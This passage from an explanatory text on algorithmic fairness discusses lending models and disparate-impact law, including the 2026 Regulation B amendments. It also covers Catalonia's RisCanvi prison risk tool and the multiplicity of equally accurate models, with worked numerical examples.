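The average predicted risk stays the same, but the predictions spread out around it because the new model distinguishes between borrowers whom the old one grouped together. Unless the two models give every borrower the same prediction, some borrowers must be rated riskier than before. This result holds only approximately for logistic regression, but the same reasoning applies.

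A new model can lower predicted risk for most borrowers even if the average stays the same. If predicted risk falls by 0.2 percentage points for 60 of 100 borrowers, it must rise by an average of 0.3 points for the other 40. The share of a group's members whose predicted risk falls therefore doesn't show how much they gained or lost overall.

The equation also doesn't determine which group the losers belong to. Fuster and colleagues describe two ways a change of model can affect groups unequally. The new model may fit real relationships better (flexibility), or it may use the permitted variables to reconstruct a characteristic it was not given (triangulation).

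Take 24 borrowers, 12 in group A and 12 in group B, with ages distributed as follows.

| Age | Borrowers in A | Borrowers in B | Risk if only age matters | Average risk if only group matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 5 | 30% | 25% |
| 45 | 6 | 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 65 | 3 | 5 | 30% | 25% |

Suppose first that only age matters, as in the earlier example of a curved relationship. A straight line predicts a 23.3% risk for everyone. A decision tree finds the true risks, which lowers the predicted risk for 45-year-olds. They make up half of group A but only a sixth of group B, so A's average predicted risk drops to 20% and B's rises to 26.7%. Once the lender knows a borrower's age, group membership adds no information about risk.

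Suppose instead that age is irrelevant, and that everyone in A has a 20% risk and everyone in B a 28% risk. The last column shows the resulting averages. The straight line predicts 24% for all, but the tree predicts 25% at the ends of the age range and 22% in the middle, because it uses age as a weak signal of group. The tree therefore rates a 25-year-old in group A, whose true risk is 20%, as slightly riskier than the straight line does, because that age is more common in B. This is reconstruction of the group from age, and it happens even though nobody gave the model the group or intended it to use it.

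### Which route did the mortgage models take?

To test whether the random forest gained its accuracy by reconstructing race, Fuster and colleagues gave the models race as an input. If so, adding race to logistic regression should have produced most of the same gain.

Most of the improvement came from moving to the forest, not from adding race. Measured by $R^2$, adding race to the regression produced 3.4% of the total improvement, letting the effect of race vary with other variables produced another 4.4%, and moving to the forest produced the remaining 92%. The result for AUC was almost the same. For precision, which concerns how many predicted defaults were real, the forest's share was lower, at 69%. When the authors introduced the forest before race, its share was between 90% and 94% on all three measures.

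The authors conclude that the unequal effects come mostly from flexibility. This seems right, but their calculation divides up the gain in accuracy, not the gap between groups. A factor that contributes little to accuracy could in principle contribute more to the gap. The forest was also somewhat better than the regression at predicting from the same variables whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic. Its $R^2$ was 0.081 against 0.062, although the AUC was nearly the same.

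A more accurate model may not justify the higher prices some borrowers pay because of it. A borrower who pays more because a random forest detected a pattern that predicts default is at least paying for a better estimate of their own risk. But that pattern may reflect past discrimination. If such discrimination has made Black borrowers more likely to combine a low income with a weak credit record, a lender using a model that correctly estimates the combined risk will charge them for it more precisely.

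### Approvals and interest rates

A higher predicted risk can mean a refusal or merely a dearer loan. Fuster and colleagues therefore added a model of competition, in which lenders set each borrower's interest rate so that the loan just breaks even:

$$\frac{(1-P)(1+R)L+P\tilde L}{1+\rho}=L$$

Here $L$ is the amount lent, $R$ the interest rate, $P$ the probability of default, $\tilde L$ the amount the lender recovers after a default, and $\rho$ the lender's cost of money. Take a one-year loan of 100 with a recovery of 70 and a cost of money of 3%. A borrower with a 2% probability of default would pay about 3.7%, and one with a 4% probability about 4.4%. A higher rate also makes default more likely, so for some borrowers no rate lets the lender break even, and the lender refuses them.

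The slides give these results. The spread is the borrower's rate minus the average rate at the time, in percentage points.

| Group | Approved: regression | Approved: forest | Average spread: regression | Average spread: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
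| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

Approvals rise in every group, and most among Black applicants, because the random forest can identify acceptable risks among people the logistic regression would have rejected. Average interest rates fall for White and Asian borrowers and rise for the other two groups. For Black borrowers the rise is 0.038 percentage points, or about 76 dollars a year on a 200,000 dollar loan. Rates also vary more within each group, with the standard deviation of the rate spread growing by about 26% for Black borrowers and 20% for White non-Hispanic borrowers.

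The average spread for Black borrowers rises partly because the random forest approves riskier people at high interest rates. But the gap between groups also widens among people who get a loan under both models. Their average spread falls from −0.10 to −0.12 for White and Asian borrowers and rises from about −0.04 to −0.03 for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

These figures depend more on assumptions than the predictions do. The data show only the rate each borrower actually paid, and lenders may have charged more to people they distrusted. To limit this problem, the authors used only fully documented loans backed by government-sponsored mortgage companies, where lenders had less room to act on private impressions. They also scaled down the estimated effect of interest on default, because the raw estimate was about 1.7 times the causal one. The directions of the effects are plausible, but the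 estimates are not reliable to three decimal places.

Which model is fairer depends on whether one counts access to mortgages or their price. A Black applicant whom the regression refused and the forest accepts gains a lot, while many others pay a little more. No statistical test can determine how to weigh that gain against the higher prices.

### A smaller lender, with a refusal at stake

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. None of the models used sensitive attributes as inputs. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the network would correctly rank the defaulter as riskier in about 58 more pairs than logistic regression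 would, a bigger improvement than in the American study.

The gap between groups also grew. Alcarva's selection ratio, which divides the approval rate of a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group by that of the other applicants, fell from 0.67 with the regression to 0.58 with the network. Even the regression approved creditworthy members of the group 16.5 percentage points less often than other creditworthy applicants.

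In the American simulation, the same ratio for Black and White applicants rose slightly, from 0.86 to 0.87. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulated lenders could charge riskier borrowers higher interest rates, and refused them only when no rate would be profitable. A lender with a fixed cut-off score would instead refuse applicants near the cut-off whenever their predicted risk rose. The two studies also cover different countries, products and groups, so this explanation is a guess.

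Alcarva then tried to repair the models. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced the AUC by 1.1 points, that is, by 0.011. The usual version of the method, called reweighing, gives a borrower in group $a$ with outcome $y$ the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

Suppose 5 of 20 borrowers in a small group and 10 of 80 in a large one default, for an overall default rate of 15%. The formula gives each defaulter in the small group a weight of $0.2\times0.15/0.05=0.6$ and each defaulter in the large group a weight of 1.2. The weighted default rate is then 15% in both groups, so the model trains as if they had repaid equally well.

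The weights may correct the model or distort it, depending on what produced the original 25% and 12.5%. If those figures reflect how the lender treated or recorded people, the weights may bring the model closer to the truth. If the same figures will recur among future borrowers, the weights make the model understate one group's risk and overstate the other's. The designer has to decide which case applies, or decide that equal access is worth some misstatement of risk.

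The small loss of AUC doesn't settle this either, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged. The scores in this study also seem to have been poor as probabilities to begin with. Alcarva reports a Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.162 for the regression. A model that gave every applicant the same probability of 15.2% would have scored about 0.129. A lender could perhaps use such scores to rank applicants, but shouldn't use them to set interest rates.

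### Does flexibility harm fairness in general?

The variance equation guarantees that some borrowers lose, but not that they come from a disadvantaged group. If the risk in the example had been 30% for the 45-year-olds and 10% for everyone else, the same switch to a tree would have helped most of group B.

A less flexible model can also be the less fair one. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker et al., 2020) studied pruning, which shrinks a trained neural network by deleting many of its connections, in networks that classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Pruning hardly changed overall accuracy, but errors rose disproportionately for groups that were rare in the training photographs. A plausible explanation is that the networks had been using their extra capacity for unusual cases, so accuracy on those cases fell first.

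A model's design may matter as much as its size. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2023), Dooley and colleagues compared many face recognition architectures and found that the gaps between groups varied with the architecture. They then searched automatically over architectures and training settings and found networks that were more accurate and had smaller gaps than the existing ones. Bell and Sagun's image experiments, described earlier, also suggest that design matters.

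This older evidence concerns images, and we can't assume it applies to loans, but Alcarva's 2026 figures fit it fairly well. A second repair method, adversarial debiasing, trains a model against another model that tries to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output. The repaired model outperformed plain logistic regression on both selection ratio (0.84 versus 0.67) and AUC (0.765 versus 0.734). A lender that kept logistic regression for the sake of fairness would therefore have made a poor choice, though adopting the neural network without checking its effects would have been even worse for the marginalised group.

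### The less discriminatory alternative

The American legal doctrine of disparate impact fits this situation closely. It treats a neutral-looking practice as discrimination when the practice falls harder on a protected group, even though nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court developed the idea for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and regulators applied it to credit under the name "effects test". *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces the old official wording. Under that wording, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it served a genuine business purpose and no practice with a smaller disparity could reasonably serve that purpose "as well".

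The test would apply to the neural network in three steps. First, the challenger shows that the network's approval rate for one group is 58% of its rate for the other. Second, the lender replies that it needs accurate predictions of default. Third, the two sides dispute whether another model would predict about as well with a smaller gap. The repaired network is an obvious candidate, with a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC 2.7 points lower, and they would argue over whether that drop in AUC is small enough.

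This third step matters more for statistical models than for older lending rules because many models can be nearly equally accurate yet treat people differently (see the case of prison release in Catalonia). Black, Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that firms in fields such as lending and hiring should therefore have a duty to make a reasonable search for fairer models. The lender has the data and code and already compares models during development, while an applicant who suspects discrimination usually can't retrain anything. If an equally good model with a smaller gap exists, it is hard for the lender to argue that its business needs the larger gap.

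In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "vertical" search, which adjusts the settings of one kind of model, from a "horizontal" search, which compares model families. They recommend the horizontal search as an undemanding first step for lenders with few resources, and apply it to American mortgage data from 2021. Their approach, which builds on work by Lee and Floridi, plots each candidate model's effect on access to loans against its harm to minority borrowers, and leaves people to choose between the candidates. Most of the team work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group that campaigns and litigates on these questions, but the proposal is sensible because the two lending studies show how much results can change when only the model family changes.

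### What a search can and cannot find

Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true approval gap of 10 percentage points. It measures each gap on a test sample with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 6.2 points on average, purely by luck. Models tested on the same applicants share much of their error, so the understatement is usually smaller, but it doesn't vanish. Testing the selected model on fresh data would correct for this, but a small lender may not have such data for a small group.

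Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), argue that a formal definition of such an algorithm is problematic without held-out data. With enough freedom, one can always build a rule that fits past cases very well and looks fair on them, but this doesn't show how the rule will perform on future applicants. They conclude that the definition can't be purely quantitative and has to include a standard of reasonableness, as the law often does.

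They also identify mathematical limits. In a simple example of such a limit, two groups of 100 people have default rates of 10% and 20%, and the lender knows exactly who will default. It refuses 10 people in one group and 20 in the other. To equalise the approval rates, it must lend to 10 people who will default, refuse 10 who would repay, or mix the two, so at least 5% of its decisions will be wrong. No search can avoid this while the base rates differ. Real models are far from perfect, though, and can often be improved before they reach any such limit.

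Searching can also be computationally hard, since nobody can examine every possible model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas consider the mathematical and computational obstacles too weak to rule out useful searches in practice. That seems the right conclusion for a legal duty to search. A failed search doesn't prove that no fairer model exists, but a lender can't use the difficulty of searching as an excuse for never having tried.

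"Less discriminatory" also needs a careful definition. A lender can raise the selection ratio by refusing more people in the better-off group, without helping anyone in the other group. A model can also narrow the gap in approvals while widening the gap in interest rates, as the American simulation showed.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B is its implementing federal rule. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2026) issued amendments that remove the effects test from the regulation and state that the test does not apply under the Act. Neutral criteria now count as discriminatory only if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. On this reading, a forest that reconstructed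 race without anyone intending it would be lawful under the Act, as would one whose unequal effects came from its flexibility.

The CFPB's main reason is that the regulation must match the words of the statute, which it holds outweighs the interests of people who had relied on the old reading. According to *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, by the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, the CFPB also noted that the Supreme Court has not recognised disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law. The change also carries out an April 2025 executive order requiring agencies to stop using the doctrine.

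According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and the CFPB adopted it as proposed. NCLC argues in its article that regulators and courts had read the Act the other way for some 50 years, and that Congress amended it several times without correcting them. It also cites a Senate report that used *Griggs* as the model for the Act's ban.

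The legal dispute is largely about whether the words "on the basis of" can cover effects. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and said such claims are available where a statute refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's mindset. The employment statute in *Griggs* forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status. The CFPB's best argument is that the credit statute has no such phrase, and its opponents' best argument is the legislative history. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

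Two lawsuits are under way. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs, including SolasAI, which sells software for finding less discriminatory models, sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the whole final rule, objecting to the CFPB's reading of the Act and to the agency's procedure, including a comment period of only 32 days and a deficient analysis of costs and benefits. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the amendments took effect on 21 July. Written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), written for the lawyers in the second suit, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed it in Boston's federal district court on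 29 October.

The change affects mortgages less than credit cards, car loans and personal loans, because the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and *Inclusive Communities* still stands. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but the repeal can't overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. For the other loans, borrowers must now persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation or rely on state law. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's own statute still covers discriminatory effects, and in May 2026 Maryland added protection against such effects to its fair housing law.

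New Jersey has gone furthest, adopting a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending and automated decision tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). According to the association, the rule requires the lender to prove that no less discriminatory way to reach its goal existed, whereas federal law requires the challenger to prove that one did. The lender's burden is heavy because nobody can prove that a search for alternative models was exhaustive. The state could reasonably accept a documented, competent search instead.

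The association also argues that the safest way to comply would be to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. This objection is strongest against reweighting by race, which uses each borrower's race during training even if the finished model does not take race as an input. It is weaker against a lender that trains several models without race and consults race only to compare their effects, though race still affects which model the lender uses.

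## Prison release in Catalonia: choosing among equally accurate models

A duty to look for a less discriminatory model makes sense only because many models can predict about equally well. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It lets a designer choose the fairest of several good models, but it also means that which one the designer happens to pick can change a person's result and, in Catalonia's prisons, affect when that person is released.

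### The tool in use

Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend or cause harm. Staff assess each prisoner on 43 risk factors, such as age at first offence, education, drug use and family support, and the tool returns a risk level of low, medium or high. Prison psychologists, social workers and lawyers take this level into account in their evaluations, which judges consider when deciding on parole. The risk level also informs changes to sentence conditions and the choice of rehabilitation programme.

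Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit that drew on internal data and source code, describes how RisCanvi works. The tool separately predicts self-harm, violence inside prison, breaches of the sentence (such as not returning from leave), general reoffending and violent reoffending. Logistic regression, introduced in a 2017 revision, produces the scores for general reoffending and breaches. The other three scores are sums of points, with weights that experts chose in 2010. A shorter version with ten factors screens prisoners who may not need the full assessment.

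The short version's score for violence inside prison shows what the experts had to decide. A prisoner gets 3 points for a history of violence, 3 for misconduct in prison, 3 for drug or alcohol problems and 2 for lacking money, and loses 3 if already sentenced. A score of 5 or more counts as high risk. A sentenced prisoner with a violent history, a drug problem and no money scores 5, while the same person with money scores 3 and counts as low risk.

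### What the auditors found

On the full scale for general reoffending, Dribia found that the high level included only 19% of the people who went on to reoffend, along with 6% of those who didn't. The AUC, which measures how well the scores rank people, was 0.65.

Dribia attributes the many missed cases partly to cut-offs that prioritize avoiding false alarms, and advises against letting an algorithm choose them. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the tool's development, similarly told Euronews that the people in charge can change the balance between the two kinds of error (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*). Moving a cut-off does change that balance, but it doesn't improve a weak ranking.

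Dribia reported no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality on the full scale. This finding depends on its definition, which counts a gap as discriminatory only if the historically disadvantaged group has a clearly higher error rate. For general reoffending, the full scale wrongly flagged foreigners at 0.56 times the rate for Spaniards, and under-30s at 1.2 times the rate for older prisoners. The short scale missed foreign reoffenders 1.9 times as often as Spanish ones. The auditors also found that the running code used a cut-off of 0.97, while the documentation gave 3.20.

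A second audit, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, relied on interviews and public data. It concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair, that prisoners knew little about it and that staff changed its results in fewer than 5% of cases. Staff may agree with most results, but such a low rate is weak evidence that human review catches the errors. Eticas used release data from 2015, and Andrés Pueyo replied that the tool had changed substantially since then.

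### From legal rules to labels

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, set out to build a better model from more data. They first needed to know who had reoffended, which RisCanvi defines as committing a crime within five years of release and entering prison to serve a sentence for it. A return to prison isn't enough to show reoffending, because courts are slow. Someone freed in 2012 may go back in 2013 for a burglary committed in 2010.

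Singh and Castillo wrote a program that goes through each person's later court cases, skips the case behind the sentence just served and looks for crimes dated after the release. For people in pre-trial detention it uses the date of detention. Specialists at the Catalan justice department checked random samples and explained each mistake, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until its labels matched the specialists'. They then checked it against existing labels for releases from 2010 to 2015. The resulting data set has 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's current training data.

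Some tools, including the American COMPAS, use rearrest as the target instead. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between groups. But their own target leaves out unsolved crimes and crimes that courts punish without prison, so if judges imprison one group more readily for the same offence, that group will appear to reoffend more.

Singh and Castillo trained the models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, whose five-year follow-up ended in 2024. This imitates real use, but at the start of 2019 nobody could know whether a person freed in 2017 would stay out of prison for five years, although some had already gone back. So they kept the 1,958 known reoffenders from 2015 to 2018 and left out everyone else released in those years. Reoffenders therefore make up about 55% of the training data but only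 29% of the test group. Training only on releases from 2010 to 2014, for which outcomes were complete, gave lower accuracy.

### Progress must not raise the score

The chosen model family, $H$, consists of scoring rules with whole-number weights:

$$\text{score}(x)=\lambda_0+\sum_{j=1}^{43}\lambda_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a prisoner's value on factor $j$. It is 0, 0.5 or 1, with higher values for answers that experts consider riskier. The weight $\lambda_j$ is 25, 50, 100 or a whole number from 0 to 9. The constant $\lambda_0$ can be negative, and the rule flags anyone with a score of at least 0.1. Staff could calculate the score by hand.

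No factor can have a negative weight. If prisoners with more education happened to return to prison more often in the records, an unrestricted regression could add points when a prisoner finished a course. Singh and Castillo's family of models excludes such a rule, however well it might predict. A designer could defend the restriction on epistemic grounds, as protection against flukes. But it also reflects the view that prisoners should not be worse off for improving themselves, and it applies regardless of the data.

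The guarantee is slightly weaker than Singh and Castillo's statement that progress lowers the score, because a factor can have zero weight, in which case progress on it doesn't change the score. The guarantee also covers more than rehabilitation, since the 23 factors that can change over time include lack of money, the distance between home and prison and, for women, having been a victim of gender violence. Under the same restriction, these factors can add points but never remove them.

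Training minimised the average of the false positive and false negative rates. When 29% of people reoffend, this gives missing one reoffender about 2.4 times the weight of wrongly flagging one person who doesn't reoffend. Like the hospital's ratio in the earlier example, this ratio doesn't come from the records.

### Accuracy and group gaps

Singh and Castillo compared their scoring rules with RisCanvi and with CatBoost, the replacement Dribia had recommended. CatBoost builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Balanced accuracy averages the share of reoffenders flagged and the share of non-reoffenders cleared, so random guessing gives 50%. The gaps are the largest differences between any two groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

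| 2019 releases | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| **False positive rate** | 5.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% |
| **False negative rate** | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% |
| **Gap in false positive rates (points)** | 7.5 | 11.4 | 2.5 |
| **Gap in false negative rates (points)** | 15.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

RisCanvi has the highest plain accuracy, but a rule that flagged nobody would have reached about 71%. Its balanced accuracy is low partly because its cut-off for high risk is strict, and probably also because it ranks people by risk less well than the other models. Moving a cut-off can't normally raise balanced accuracy above the AUC, and Dribia put its AUC at 0.65 on an older set of releases. The scoring rules do about as well as CatBoost, which undermines the case for replacing RisCanvi with a more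 complicated model.

The small gaps between groups are less certain. The scoring rules' gap in false positive rates was 30 percentage points in the training data and 2.5 in the test year, so the smaller gap may not last. Women make up under 4% of all releases, so the test group probably includes only about 70. Wrongly flagging one more woman would raise their false positive rate by about two percentage points.

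### Equal accuracy, different people

Singh and Castillo then searched for rules with smaller group gaps among those that were nearly as good as the best one. Let $L(f)$ be the loss of rule $f$ on the training records, $\hat f$ the best rule found and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. The near-equals form the set

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\{f\in H:\;L(f)\le L(\hat f)+\varepsilon\}$$

This is the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The designer also chooses $\varepsilon$, which sets how much accuracy they will give up for other aims.

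In a hypothetical example, two rules score ten released prisoners on two factors, drug dependence and having no plans for life after prison. Rule A gives 2 points for drug dependence and 1 for having no plans, rule B does the reverse, and both flag anyone with at least 2 points.

| Factors present | People | Reoffended | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | Flag | Flag |
| Drug dependence only | 2 | 1 | Flag | Clear |
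| No plans only | 2 | 1 | Clear | Flag |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | Clear | Clear |

Each rule misses one reoffender and wrongly flags one other person. Both are 80% accurate and have the same error rates, so these figures give no reason to prefer either one. But four of the ten people get a different result depending on which rule the prison adopts.

### How often do the models agree?

Self-consistency is the probability that two models drawn at random from a set agree about a particular person. If $r_x$ of $K$ models are wrong about person $x$, then $r_x(K-r_x)$ pairs consist of one wrong and one right model, and those are the pairs that disagree. Therefore

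$$SC(x)=1-\frac{r_x(K-r_x)}{\binom{K}{2}}$$

where $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. Singh and Castillo proved a lower bound on the average of this quantity over all people. Let $\mu$ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and $\delta$ the fractional part of $\mu$. Then

$$\text{average } SC\;\ge\;1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{\binom{K}{2}}$$

For a given total number of errors, models disagree most when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. Rules A and B are each wrong 20% of the time, so $\mu=\delta=0.4$ and the bound is $1-(0.64-0.24)=0.6$. They agree about exactly six people in ten, which is the lowest agreement the bound allows. If both had been wrong about the same two people, they would have agreed about everyone.

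The Catalan search produced 78 rules with $\varepsilon$ at most 0.01. If such rules are wrong about 35% of the time, as the scoring rules were on the test group, the bound allows average agreement as low as 54%. Actual average agreement was 91%, and all 78 rules agreed about nearly 70% of people. The rules' weights varied widely, but the rules tended to be wrong about the same people and disagreed mostly about those close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that banning negative weights and requiring small gaps between groups may have increased agreement by narrowing the choice of rules. Earlier studies that found more disagreement, including some on COMPAS data, had no such restrictions.

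Disagreement was therefore much milder than the bound allows, but for roughly 560 of the 1,881 people, at least one of the 78 rules gave a different answer from the others. Nobody has listed the whole Rashomon set, and Singh and Castillo leave open whether it contains other rules that would change a given person's result. Rules that agree can also be wrong. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that a system which sends only disputed cases to a human reviewer will let through the errors that all its models share.

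### Giving everyone the lowest risk

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 rules produces, so one favourable rule is enough to clear a prisoner. They appeal to *favor rei*, the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. A false alarm harms the prisoner, who usually can't see the scoring rule and so can't point out that an equally accurate one would have given a better result. The policy gives the prisoner that better result automatically, without an appeal. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" before release, which Singh and Castillo interpret as acknowledging that doubt remains.

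The policy's false positive rate was 27.8% and its false negative rate 31.1%. With about 545 reoffenders and 1,336 others in the test group, the published rates correspond to roughly these numbers of people:

| | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **RisCanvi** | 459 | 69 |
| **Typical scoring rule** | 93 | 574 |
| **Lowest-risk policy** | 170 | 371 |

Compared with a typical scoring rule, the policy misses 77 more reoffenders and wrongly flags 203 fewer people. This is an improvement if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Many victims of crime would put the ratio higher. One can also object that *favor rei* concerns whether a person committed a past crime, and that extending it to forecasts moves some of the risk to people who have no part in the proceedings. Compared with RisCanvi, the policy would catch 289 more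 reoffenders and wrongly flag 302 more people, so it isn't lenient by present standards.

A prison could also settle disagreements between models by averaging them, but staff would then find it harder to explain a score. It could pick a model at random for each person, which gives everybody the same chances, but Singh and Castillo cite evidence that people tend to dislike such lotteries. The lowest-risk policy had higher balanced accuracy than averaging, random selection or taking the highest risk. Its overall accuracy was 71.2%, and its gap in false positive rates was only 0.5 points.

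This success depended a lot on the data. In the example of rules A and B, the lowest-risk policy flags only the two people with both factors. It misses two reoffenders and wrongly flags nobody, so it is 80% accurate, the same as either rule alone. In Catalonia, as Singh and Castillo acknowledge, most people don't reoffend, and the training data lacked many of the recently freed people who would stay out of prison. The individual rules flagged too many people, and leniency corrected for this. Raising the cut-off of a single rule might have worked as well, but their comparison doesn't include this.

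Whoever chooses $\varepsilon$ and the number of rules also decides how lenient the policy is, because adding a rule to the pool can lower a person's score but never raise it. The policy works without adjustment only for yes-or-no results, where all the rules share a cut-off. Before a prison could use it for three risk levels, someone would have to put the scores on a common scale, because 20 points under one rule may mean something different under another.

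Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to remove the disagreement between models. One of their methods finds the two models that disagree most on a set of validation records and checks which does worse where they disagree. It then moves that model's predictions towards the recorded outcomes and the average prediction of all the models, and repeats the process with other pairs. This reduced disagreement in their experiments while accuracy stayed competitive. The method relies on evidence about which model is wrong, so it seems preferable where there is enough such evidence. Another of their methods reverses the recorded outcome of training cases that the models confidently get wrong. This would be hard to defend in a prison, because someone who reoffended when the models confidently predicted otherwise would enter the training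 data as someone who stayed out of prison.

### The same problem in medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks to diagnose patients from medical images. For each combination of data set and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments differed significantly from the best in their group. But the copies disagreed about anywhere from 1.2% of patients, for one design on blood-cell images, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. The 30% of Catalan prisoners with a disputed result is in the middle of that range.

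Calling the models "equally valid" is generous in some of these cases. Accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points between copies of one network for breast ultrasounds, and a small test set can fail to reveal even a large real difference. In practice, though, a hospital with the same data couldn't tell which copy was best. Performance on validation images was also a poor guide to performance on test images.

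Larger networks reduced the disagreement when they were also more accurate. On retinal scans, for example, a larger network raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of patients on whom all 50 copies agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. Where accuracy didn't improve, the disagreement hardly changed. For the remaining disputed cases, Lockfisch and colleagues recommend that the system make no prediction and refer the patient to a doctor.

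The lowest-risk policy would be a bad way to resolve these disputes in medicine, because a lower score nearly always benefits a prisoner but does not benefit a patient with an undetected tumour. Referring disputed cases to an expert suits medicine better. It could also suit prisons if the staff who received the cases really reconsidered them.

### When conditions change

Models that perform equally well on held-out data can also differ in how well they perform under new conditions. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, a term associated with D'Amour and colleagues (2022). The training data and the usual test don't show which of the models will keep working.

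For example, suppose drug treatment improves and jobs become scarce, so that people with only a drug problem no longer reoffend and people with only a lack of plans always do. Rule A now wrongly flags two people and misses two others, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Rule B gets everyone right. Testing the rules on the original ten people could not have revealed this, though someone who knew about the new treatment might have predicted it.

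In Catalonia, 44% of people released from prison from 2010 to 2014 reoffended, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. RisCanvi's full-scale AUC for violent reoffending fell from 0.80 in the original 2010 study to 0.69 in a 2017 review and 0.68 in Dribia's audit. Dribia offers several explanations, including changed patterns of reoffending and the original study's use of the same data to build and test the tool. Testing on a later year, as Singh and Castillo did, is a better check than testing on random records set aside from the same years, but it covers only changes that had occurred by 2019.

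### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies the assessment of reoffending risk as a high-risk use. Providers of such systems must show an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and inconsistencies, and must keep evaluating the systems once they are in use. The Act doesn't specify what error rate is appropriate. A regulator could therefore judge the same RisCanvi predictions acceptable for their 71.5% accuracy or unacceptable for their 84.3% false negative rate. High average accuracy also doesn't show that a person's result would stay the same under another equally accurate model.

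As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties and gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in use. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the August 2026 date. It is also debatable whether the Act covers all of RisCanvi, since Dribia doesn't regard the three hand-weighted scores as artificial intelligence.

Regular evaluation can lead to retraining, which may bring back the arbitrariness in another form. A prisoner who finishes a course between two assessments might gain nothing if the new model gives education less weight. The ban on negative weights doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each model separately and not to changes between models.

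## Chest X-rays: putting the cost of a missed illness into the loss function

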